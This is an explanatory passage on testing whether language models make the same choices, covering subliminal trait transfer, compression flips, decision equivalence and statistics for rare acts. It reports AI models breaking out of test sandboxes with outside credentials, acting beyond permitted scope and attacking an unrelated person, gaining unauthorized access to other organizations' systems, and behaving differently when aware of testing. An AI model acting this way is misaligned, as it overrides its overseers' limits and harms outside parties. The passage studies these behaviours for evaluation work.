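We can convert each accuracy into a distance. For any model, "the classifier names this model" is an event, and the total variation distance between two models is at least the difference in how often this event occurs for their texts. Averaging over all pairs of *N* models, a classifier with accuracy *a* implies:

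average distance ≥ (*a* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Average distance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% | 0.96 |
| Replies translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 0.90 |
| Paraphrased replies | 91.4% | 0.89 |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 0.86 |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 0.66 |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% | 0.48 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in meaning as well as in style. The paraphrases alone don't establish this, because a paraphrase by GPT-4o mini can preserve the order of the points, the length and some of the vocabulary along with the meaning. The summaries are better evidence, since they remove most of the layout and detail, and the average distance is still at least 0.48.

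A language model that compared the replies described GPT-4o's as detailed and full of background, and Claude's as limited to the essentials. Replies that differ in this way fail the entailment test, because the longer reply entails the shorter one, but the shorter one doesn't entail the added background. These five models are therefore not paraphrase equivalent for open-ended requests, although they may well be for a question like "What is the capital of France?"

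This is compatible with the similarities that Jiang and colleagues found. Two models can both compare time to a river in most of their replies and still be easy to tell apart, because a classifier needs only some consistent difference, while average similarity mostly reflects what the replies share.

Closely related models are harder to distinguish. A classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen 2.5 had written a response with 59.8 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 25. Training on the same text also makes models harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at separating the two fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where guessing gives 50. A developer can therefore pass on many of a model's habits to its successor by training the successor on the model's replies.

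### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

Training on a model's outputs can also pass on traits that no reader would find in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which a "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and given an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence "845, 778, 982". A "student" model is trained on the resulting numbers. When asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

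The experiment bears on whether the meaning of a model's outputs captures everything relevant to its character. For most purposes, one arbitrary list of numbers is as good as another, so a tester would put all valid lists in one meaning class. The teacher would then match an ordinary model perfectly on this task, even though its outputs contain enough information to pass the teacher's preference to another model.

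How often the teacher produces each number carries part of the information. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with random ones with the same number frequencies but no other pattern. The random lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small models, and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another family. A test of the sampling distribution could detect a shift in these frequencies, but sorting outputs by meaning discards it.

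The effect depends heavily on how closely the student is related to the teacher. Cloud and colleagues explained mathematically why it occurs when both start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. The researchers found little such transfer between different models.

Later experiments mostly agree. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen and Llama students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a skill. A student improved at counting letters after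 training on unrelated answers from a more skilled copy of the same model, but a student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control.

Trait transfer does not strictly require shared starting weights, however. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. When student and teacher were the same model, 97 percent did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. These figures fell to 19 percent and 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that transfer weakens because the trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal activity, and the parts of that direction that affect unrelated text are largely specific to one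 model.

Subliminal learning shows that two models can match in meaning in one kind of context and differ in another. Their number lists can match perfectly in meaning even if only one of the models prefers cats. This doesn't show that two models could match in meaning everywhere and still differ in what they prefer, because anyone who asks the teacher about its favorite animal will see the preference in the meaning of the answer. The experiments also matter to developers, because a successor that starts from its predecessor's weights and trains on that model's outputs may acquire preferences that nobody could find by reading the training data. Number lists will pass on much less if the successor starts from different weights, but other researchers cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that ordinary prose can carry a preference from one model family to another.

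## Matching choices in consequential decisions

Decision equivalence compares the probabilities that two models give to each choice in a stated set of consequential decisions, and ignores their wording and reasons. Testing for it requires a list of scenarios, the choices available in each, and a decision map, which is a rule that assigns each completion to a choice.

A decision is consequential if a different choice would make a large difference to someone, especially if nobody can undo it. A customer can appeal a refused refund, but a company may never recover a deleted database. Medicine has a formula for weighing such costs. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, start from a rule under which a doctor treats a patient if the probability of disease exceeds:

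threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

Harm is what a healthy patient loses through treatment, and benefit is what a sick patient gains from it. If the benefit is 20 times the harm, the doctor should treat anyone whose risk of being sick exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. Two doctors, or two models, can therefore agree that a patient's risk is 20 percent and still choose differently because they weigh harm against benefit differently.

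Whoever chooses the test scenarios determines what a match can show. A hospital would choose triage decisions, and a bank would choose transfers. A developer who wants to claim that a successor model makes the same choices as its predecessor could leave out scenarios where the two differ, or train the successor on the listed ones. A match is stronger evidence if an outsider writes the list before the successor exists and keeps part of it private.

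### Turning a reply into a choice

Liu and colleagues read choices directly from a model's probabilities. They described 768 women to four models, giving eight facts about each, such as age, blood pressure and glucose level. The models had to classify each woman's risk of developing diabetes as HIGH or LOW. A model can begin the same answer with "HIGH", "High" or "high", so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the single tokens that mean HIGH, did the same for LOW, and computed:

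*P*(HIGH | HIGH or LOW) = *P*(HIGH) / (*P*(HIGH) + *P*(LOW))

Suppose a model gives "HIGH" a probability of 0.25, "High" 0.20, "high" 0.05 and "LOW" 0.30, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens. The three spellings of HIGH add up to 0.50, so the formula gives HIGH a probability of 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.625. Greedy decoding would print "LOW", the most probable single token, although HIGH is the more probable choice.

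The formula ignores the remaining 0.20 of the probability, some of which may fall on the first word of a reply such as "I can't tell from this information". A model that gave HIGH tokens 0.05 and LOW tokens 0.03 would also get 0.625, although it would rarely make either choice. A tester comparing two models should therefore keep a third class for all other tokens. The method also requires the choice to be in the first token. If a model reasons before it answers, the tester has to sample whole replies and count the choices.

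When the prompt didn't mention costs, the models chose as follows:

| Model | Rated HIGH, among women who developed diabetes | Rated HIGH, among women who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 51% |

These differences seem to come from the models' different thresholds for acting on risk, since their internal activity carried similar information about it. Liu and colleagues used each model's internal activity to predict which women would develop diabetes. For all four models, the prediction ranked a randomly chosen woman who developed diabetes above a randomly chosen woman who did not 81 to 83 percent of the time.

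How much the difference matters depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. At the rates in the table, for 100 women of each kind, Qwen 2.5 7B would miss 2 cases and raise 72 false alarms, while Llama 3.1 8B would miss 12 cases and raise 51. If both mistakes count as one unit of harm, the totals are 74 for Qwen and 63 for Llama. If a missed case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, they are 112 and 291. A tester who sets an equivalence margin for decisions should take these harms into account, because a margin stated only as a percentage of changed choices treats both mistakes alike.

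Choices also depend on wording. In further trials, the prompt stated how many times worse one mistake was than the other, in one of three phrasings with the same meaning. A model should have moved toward HIGH as a missed case went from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and toward LOW as a false alarm went from 2 to 20 times as bad as a missed case. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed both checks. Qwen 2.5 32B passed with the original phrasing, but when the prompt described a missed diagnosis as "[X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", the model moved toward LOW as X increased. A list of scenarios should therefore include several phrasings of each decision.

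For longer replies, a person or a second model has to judge which choice the text represents. When a model acts through software, the decision map can use the record of what happened, such as whether a payment went through. A text reply can also be a consequential decision in itself, for example if a patient asks whether to go to the hospital and the model answers "wait until Monday."

### Three versions of the grade

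Saying that two models make the same decisions can mean that they have the same most likely choice in each scenario, that they make some choice at the same overall rate across all scenarios, or that they make it at the same rate in each scenario. Only the third is decision equivalence as defined here. The next table gives four models' probabilities of approving two kinds of faulty invoice.

| Model | Unsigned invoice | Duplicate invoice | Overall rate |
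|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Like E, F would usually approve the unsigned invoice and reject the duplicate, but it approves far more invoices overall. G has the same overall approval rate as E but would usually reject the unsigned invoice and approve the duplicate. H has the same most likely choices and overall approval rate as E, but it approves duplicates half as often.

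If two models have the same rate in every scenario, they also have the same overall rate and, unless two choices tie, the same most likely choices. But neither the same overall rate nor the same most likely choices implies the same rate in every scenario. E and G, for example, have the same overall rate but an average gap of 0.40 per scenario. The gap between two overall rates cannot exceed the average gap per scenario, so if the overall rates differ, the rates must also differ in at least one scenario.

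### Agreement beyond chance

Rare choices make it easy to overestimate how well two models agree. Suppose a tester runs an old model and its successor once in each of 100 scenarios, and each model acts badly in three, with no overlap. Both models act badly 3 percent of the time, and both act well in 94 scenarios, so their raw agreement is 94 percent. But knowing where the old model acts badly doesn't help predict where the successor will.

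Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models' bad acts were unrelated, both would act well in 0.97 × 0.97 of the scenarios and badly in 0.03 × 0.03, which gives a chance agreement of 0.9418. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The rates would be the same if some of the bad acts coincided:

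| Scenarios in which both act badly | Rate for each model | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 94% | −0.03 |
| 1 | 3% | 96% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3% | 98% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 3% | 100% | 1 |

If each model's three scenarios were picked at random, the two sets would have no scenario in common about 91 percent of the time, so the slightly negative value doesn't mean that the successor avoids its predecessor's mistakes.

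Kappa has a noise floor of its own, because a stochastic model may not agree with itself. Suppose both models act badly with a probability of exactly 3 percent in every scenario. They are then perfectly decision equivalent, but their bad acts fall in random places and kappa is expected to be about zero. If one model runs twice through the same scenarios, and *p* is its probability of acting badly in each, kappa comes out over many scenarios at about:

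κ = (variance of *p* across scenarios) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

Here *m* is the average of *p*. A model that always acts badly in three scenarios out of 100 and never in the others has a kappa of 1 with itself. One that acts badly 30 percent of the time in ten scenarios and never in the other 90 has the same overall rate but a kappa of only 0.28. A low kappa between two models is therefore evidence of a difference only if each model has a clearly higher kappa with itself. Checking this requires at least two runs of each model. If only the most likely choices matter, one run of each under greedy decoding is enough.

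### Unchanged accuracy, changed answers

Research on compressed models showed early on that models with nearly equal scores can make different choices. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models in six ways and gave the originals and the compressed versions the same seven tests. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

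Compression turns nearly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain that compression acts like a small random disturbance, so it mostly changes answers for which the top two options were close, and those answers are often wrong. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, Llama 2 70B's top option led the second by 0.76 on average when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit method, 5.0 percent of this model's right answers changed and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones did.

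Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right before compression. Compression then turns 30 right answers wrong and changes 53 wrong answers, of which 21, about 40 percent, become right. Accuracy falls only from 60.0 to 59.1 percent, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong and another 32 have moved from one wrong option to another.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of questions that a model answers correctly both before and after compression, called correctness agreement. The most striking case is Vicuna 7B, a small chat model, on Winogrande, a test with two options per question. Accuracy was 52 percent both before and after 6-bit compression. But the two versions were both right on only 29.4 percent of the questions, so each was right alone on another 22.6 percent. The model therefore changed its answer on about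 45 percent of the questions, and kappa was only about 0.1.

An accuracy of 52 percent on a two-option test is barely better than guessing. The model probably favored neither option strongly on most of these questions, so a small disturbance could change its choice. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, the kappa for Mistral 7B was 0.877.

Compression alone also can't explain some of the reported changes, which are too large. On ARC, a science test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.1 percent before compression and 64.2 percent at 8 bits. Compression to 8 bits usually does much less damage, so the two versions may have run in different software or under different scoring. The researchers also overstate how many answers flipped for Mistral 7B on ARC. Both versions were right on 68.2 percent of the questions, and they count the remaining 31.8 percent as flips, including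 questions that both versions got wrong. Based on the reported accuracies of 80.8 and 71.0 percent, about 15 percent flipped.

*Chinese Decision* (2026) presents three small models that make a decision in a single step, and compares each with its 8-bit compressed version on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points, but the top choice changed in 0.8 to 1.1 percent of cases, or roughly 2,500 to 3,300 choices per model. Between 948 and 1,240 answers per model changed from correct to incorrect, and a number in the same range changed from incorrect to correct. Changes were most common on questions that asked for a score, because neighboring scores often had similar probabilities.

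Changes other than compression also altered some top choices. In a separate check on 1,200 decisions, changing only the software that ran the largest model altered ten top choices, and changing only the precision also altered ten. Across the full benchmark, the largest shift in the probability of any single decision was between 0.17 and 0.28, depending on the model. An organization that acts whenever a probability exceeds a threshold could therefore decide some cases differently, even though the average shift is tiny.

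*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals, recording how often the top tokens differed at the same position in the same text. The share of changed top tokens was close to the average total variation distance. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and 95 percent of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average distance of 0.04 therefore typically means that about 4 percent of top tokens change. This is an empirical pattern, since the theoretical limit allows several times as many changes, and the ratio was lower on computer code for two of the models. The study covers only altered copies of the same weights, not retrained successors. It also counts every token equally, whether the change affects a comma or a refusal.

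### Tool calls at the vendors of Kimi K2

Many consequential decisions now take the form of tool calls, in which a model's output directs software to search a database, send a message or make a payment. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model, and other companies sell access to their own copies. According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, tool calls differed significantly between these services, and customers who chose a vendor by price and speed could easily miss the difference.

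The company therefore built a comparison that uses a fixed set of conversations as its scenarios, each with a description of the available tools. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, the software sends the same conversations to a vendor and compares the replies with stored ones from Moonshot's own service. The results for the Kimi K2 Thinking model from November 2025, at a temperature of 1.0, include a measure of whether the vendor's copy calls a tool in the same conversations as the official service, and another of whether its calls have the required format.

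The first measure uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (conversations in which both call a tool) / (vendor's total + official total)

Suppose the official service calls a tool in 500 of 1,000 conversations. A vendor's copy also calls a tool in 500, and both do so in 450 of the same conversations. The F1 score is 900 / 1,000, or 0.90. If they overlapped in only 250 conversations, the score would be 0.50, even though their overall rates would still match.

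Like raw agreement, F1 includes matches that arise by chance, and at a temperature of 1.0, random sampling can lower the score even between two runs of the same model. If the official service called a tool with a probability of 0.8 in every conversation, two of its own runs would have an F1 of about 0.8, so a vendor with that score could be calling the tool with exactly the same probability.

The format check is important because one badly formed call can stop a task. If 98 percent of a vendor's calls have the right format, and errors are independent, a 20-call task will be free of format errors only 67 percent of the time. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives this accumulation of errors as a reason to catch them early. Two calls can both be well formed and still be different decisions, such as a transfer of $100 and one of $100,000 to the wrong account. To test for decision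 equivalence, a bank would need a finer decision map that also accounts for the recipient and the amount.

### Choices between conflicting values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues compared separately trained models in situations meant to divide them. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in conversations with Claude. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that no reply could satisfy without favoring one value over the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting stating, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50 percent. The researchers also had models write versions in which the user clearly favored one of the two values.

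Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus then wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it, and placed every reply on it. This scale served as the decision map. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of over 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

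Closely related models also differed. After removing near-duplicate requests, Zhang and colleagues still had 9,245 scenarios in which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet were at least three points apart, which is the distance from neutral to strongly in favor. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, there were 21,953. We can't turn these counts into rates for ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the requests to provoke disagreement and gave priority to those that did. The study also used only one reply per model for each request, so some of these differences might also appear between two replies from the same model.

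Across many scenarios, models from the same developer often had similar priorities. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity more often than other models did, and OpenAI models more often favored efficiency and professional excellence. Two models can thus express values at similar overall rates and still disagree in thousands of individual scenarios.

The decision map affected what counted as a difference. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defense, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make firearms from household items. Some suggested safe alternatives, and others only refused. All five replies were rated equally acceptable under OpenAI's published rules for its models. The models match on a map with only two choices, refusing and complying, but differ on one that separates a bare refusal from a refusal with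 help, a distinction that a person in danger might well care about.

Zhang and colleagues also had three models judge 5,000 replies for compliance with those rules. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights. For example, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and one of the OpenAI models supplied it. o3 saw no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate.

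The rules allow both readings, so more careful judging can't settle this kind of disagreement. Whoever writes the decision map has to decide in advance whether leaving out a fact counts as misleading. The same judge should also assess both models. If Claude 4 Sonnet had judged one model and o3 the other, a 12.6-point gap could have appeared between two models that made identical choices.

### Near-equal rates in related models

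In November 2026, Anthropic published figures for how often its models used credentials or files from outside a test sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

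The gap between the two Mythos models proves that their decisions differ greatly. The overall gap can't exceed the average gap per scenario, so their probabilities of this behavior in the tests differed by at least about 0.36 on average. Anthropic had good reason to want this change, so anyone claiming that the two share a character would have to allow for it. On this measure, Mythos 5.2 is much closer to Opus 5.5 than to the earlier Mythos model.

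The near-equal rates of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 show that neither model did this much more often than the other in these tests, but not that they did it in the same scenarios. If each model had run once in 1,000 scenarios, the rates would correspond to 31 and 33 cases. If all 31 were among the 33, the models would differ in only two scenarios and kappa would be 0.97. If there were no overlap, they would differ in 64 and kappa would be −0.03. An operator who knows that Opus 5.5 stayed inside its sandbox on a particular task therefore can't infer from the rates that Mythos 5.2 will do the same.

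The two rates also don't measure severity, because opening an irrelevant file and using an administrator's password would each count as one case. The percentages are more precise estimates of the models' true rates when there are more scenarios. Choices in tests may not carry over to ordinary use, since awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

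A rate also depends on the list of scenarios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). That test counted different actions under different conditions, so neither 21 nor 39 percent is the model's general rate of overstepping limits. Similar rates on different lists are no evidence that two models make the same choices.

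### Stated values and actual choices

Two models' answers about what they value are a poor substitute for their choices, though asking would take much less work than testing the models in hundreds of scenarios. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares models' descriptions of their personalities with their behavior in tasks. The traits that models reported did not reliably predict their behavior. Assigning a model a persona changed its self-description in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behavior. A successor could therefore give the same answers as its predecessor on a personality questionnaire and still choose differently. A new persona could also change a model's answers while leaving its choices much the same.

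A model's stated judgment of a particular act can also conflict with its behavior. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when a replay identified the target as a real, unrelated person, even though the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately.

One possible reason is that a model can contain information without using it to choose. In the diabetes study, Liu and colleagues could tell from each model's internal activity which mistake the prompt had described as worse. Yet in most combinations of model and phrasing, the choices didn't shift correctly when the prompt changed how bad each mistake was. Similarly, a model might describe a value accurately when asked, even if that value has little influence on what it does.

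A model's statements still matter when they are what it was asked to produce. If a user asks whether a plan is ethical, the model's answer is a choice that may affect what the user does, so a tester can include the question in the list of scenarios. Matching answers are evidence that two models give similar advice, but only a test in which the models can carry out the plan shows whether they would act alike.

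## How much testing each grade takes

Tests that let a model act are slow, so a tester may run only a hundred scenarios, which can be too few to detect a real difference between two models' choices. Suppose the old model deletes files without permission in 3 percent of scenarios and its successor does so in 6 percent. With 100 scenarios for each, a standard test detects the difference less than one time in five. A guide for engineers, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), warns against treating a nonsignificant result as equivalence, and the registered plan for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) ruled out that interpretation before the test began.

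Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If the two rates are 3.0 and 3.1 percent and the tester runs a million scenarios with each model, the same test finds a difference about 98 percent of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for effects far too small to matter to come out statistically significant. The result of testing two separately trained models for exact equality therefore depends mostly on how many trials the tester runs.

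### Two questions about a statistician

Even a single model can fail such a test when someone rewords the question. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B two yes-or-no questions 168,700 times each. It answered yes to "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" about 87.0 percent of the time, and to "R.A. Fisher was a statistician. Was he a great man?" about 94.8 percent of the time. A tester would need only about 210 answers to each question to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this large.

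The paper at times attributes the shift to the dots alone, but the second question also replaces "great" with "a great man". That phrase may be read as asking about Fisher's character, whereas "great" right after "statistician" could refer to his work. The figures can't separate the effects of the two changes, but they show that a rewording most users would consider harmless can move one model's answers by nearly eight percentage points. A five-point difference between two models on one wording is smaller than that shift.

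Acharyya and colleagues respond by changing the null hypothesis. A simple null hypothesis assumes that two probabilities are equal. Their composite null hypothesis assumes only that the new question's probability lies within the range produced by harmless variation. The test works as follows:

1. The user lists questions that ought to count as the same. Here the list combined several titles and spellings of Fisher's name with "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician".
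2. The tester samples some of these versions and estimates how often the model answers yes to each.
3. The tester does the same for the new question and finds the version whose rate is closest to it.
4. If even that gap exceeds a threshold, the tester declares a difference.

In one run with a budget of five million answers, the procedure selected 26 versions, about 192,000 answers to each, and a threshold of 0.085. The test rarely flagged the dots. It easily detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with a large enough budget, the subtler change to "geneticist".

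The whole experiment took about 20 million answers and 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and cost roughly $200. The cost was low because each answer was a single word. The guarantee against false alarms required at least two million answers. It also assumes that the harmless versions' rates are spread evenly over their range, but the measured rates were not.

Mei and colleagues used a composite null hypothesis to allow for legitimate serving settings. Using the same approach for a successor's choices is riskier. Suppose an old model approves a faulty invoice between 1 and 9 percent of the time depending on the wording, and 3 percent on average. A successor that approves it 9 percent of the time on every wording stays within the old range but approves three times as many faulty invoices. The tester should therefore also give both models the same set of wordings and compare their average approval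 rates.

### How wide the margin should be

The engineers' guide recommends basing an equivalence margin on something substantive, such as a known noise floor, instead of choosing a round number. Random variation between two samples can't justify a fixed margin because it shrinks as the samples grow, whereas variation caused by rewording, server load or retraining remains however many samples the tester takes.

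Retraining is the most relevant source of variation for a successor. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models by their loss, the average surprisal per token. Two trainings of the same design with different random seeds differed by 0.013, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.021. A margin of 0.01 would therefore be too strict for two trainings of the same design. Among 10 pairs of different designs, 5 were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all 10 were at 0.03.

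The margin should be no smaller than the noise floor and no larger than the biggest tolerable difference, but sometimes no margin meets both conditions. If a bank can tolerate a change of only half a percentage point in its rate of wrongful payments, but retraining the same model typically changes that rate by two points, most retrained models will fail, including faithful ones. Widening the margin would let them pass, but the extra wrongful payments would be just as harmful.

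A margin that suits one purpose can be too wide for another. *NOLLI* (2026) tests whether models solve puzzles equally well in English and Korean, with a margin of ten percentage points. All 12 models were within that margin, although four had detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points. Ten points may be reasonable for puzzle scores, but if the old model commits some act 3 percent of the time, a successor could commit it 12 percent of the time and still be within the margin.

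### Two one-sided tests

Drug regulators faced this problem with generic medicines, which must deliver about as much of the active substance to the blood as the original. Under one earlier rule, they accepted a generic if a trial had enough power to detect a 20 percent difference and found no significant one. A drug could therefore pass in a noisier trial when it would have failed in a more precise one. In 1987 Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared this rule with a method that treats the drugs as different until the data show they are close enough. Regulators now commonly require a 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of average blood levels to lie between 80 and 125 percent.

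*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies Schuirmann's method to models that make decisions. The tester fixes a margin before seeing the data and then tries to reject two hypotheses:

- The successor's rate is higher than the original's by at least the margin.
- The successor's rate is lower than the original's by at least the margin.

If the tester can reject both at the 5 percent level, the models are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The two 5 percent risks don't add up to 10 percent, because the true difference can't be too high and too low at once. The engineers' guide uses a 95 percent interval, which is stricter.

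Suppose the margin is one percentage point. In 5,000 trials each, the old model acts badly 150 times (3.0 percent) and the successor 160 times (3.2 percent). The 90 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.37 to +0.77 points, which is inside the margin, so the successor passes. If each model had only 500 trials, with 15 bad acts for the old model and 16 for the successor, the observed rates would be the same, but the interval would run from −1.6 to +2.0 points. The tester would then have evidence of neither a difference nor equivalence, and would need more trials.

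The number of trials required for each model, if both have a true rate of *p*, is about:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

The value 1.645 comes from the 5 percent error limit on each test. The value 1.282 comes from the power, because an 80 percent chance of passing both tests allows each a 10 percent chance of failing. With *p* = 0.03 and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives about 5,000 independent trials per model. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 20,000. If the models make the choice half the time, a margin of 0.01 requires about 43,000.

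These figures are for models with identical rates. If the true rates are 3.0 and 3.5 percent, the models are still equivalent within one percentage point, but showing this takes about 15,500 trials per model because the true difference is only half a point below the margin.

A developer who only wants to show that a successor is no worse can use a non-inferiority test, which drops one of the two hypotheses. In the 3 percent example, this reduces the number of trials to about 3,600. But passing the test doesn't show that the two models behave the same. Mythos 5.2, which left its sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, would easily pass against Mythos 5, which did so in 39 percent.

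Some researchers report the smallest margin that their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. In the example with 5,000 trials, this margin is 0.77 points, so a reader who needs a margin of half a point can see that the data don't support it. Someone still has to judge whether 0.77 points is small enough for a given decision. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops the theory of margins calculated from the data.

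### What counts as a trial

Running the same scenarios repeatedly can give a less precise estimate of a model's overall rate of bad behavior than running the same number of different scenarios. For example, a model might act badly 30 percent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the others, for an overall rate of 3 percent. If a tester draws 50 scenarios and runs each 100 times, the result depends heavily on how many of the 50 are risky. The 5,000 runs estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 175 runs in 175 different scenarios would. Testing two models on the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise because the variation they share cancels out, but any variation in the difference between them from one scenario to the next remains.

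A tester can avoid the problem by limiting the claim to the 50 scenarios on the list. But decision equivalence still requires a match in every scenario. Suppose a list has 100 scenarios, each with a rate near 3 percent and a margin of one point. At 5,000 runs per scenario, two identical models would pass each test 80 percent of the time but almost never pass all 100. To give them an 80 percent chance of passing all 100, the tester needs about 13,000 runs per scenario, or 1.3 million per model.

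### Acts too rare to appear in a test

Some acts are so harmful that even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would matter. If a model commits an act with probability *p* in each trial, the probability that it never commits the act in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no case in *n* trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

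If an act never occurs in 300 trials, its true rate could still be up to 1 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without the act, or about 474,000 trials if it occurs once. At that rate, the act could still occur 100 times in a service that handles ten million such decisions. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would add about 300 false cases to 300,000 trials in which the act never occurred.

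If neither model commits the act in 300,000 trials, both rates are probably tiny, but one could still be many times the other. If both true rates were 1 in 100,000, showing that neither is more than double the other would require seeing the act about 36 times from each model, or about 3.6 million trials per model.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for serious incidents that gives an idea of the scale involved. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged. The search confirmed four already known cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million does not estimate the models' rate of such incidents, because fewer than 2 percent of the transcripts showed any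 sign of internet access. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

A tester can learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely the prompt is to produce the act. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

Their method extrapolates from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities to prompts riskier than any in the sample. It converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fit that line and extend it.

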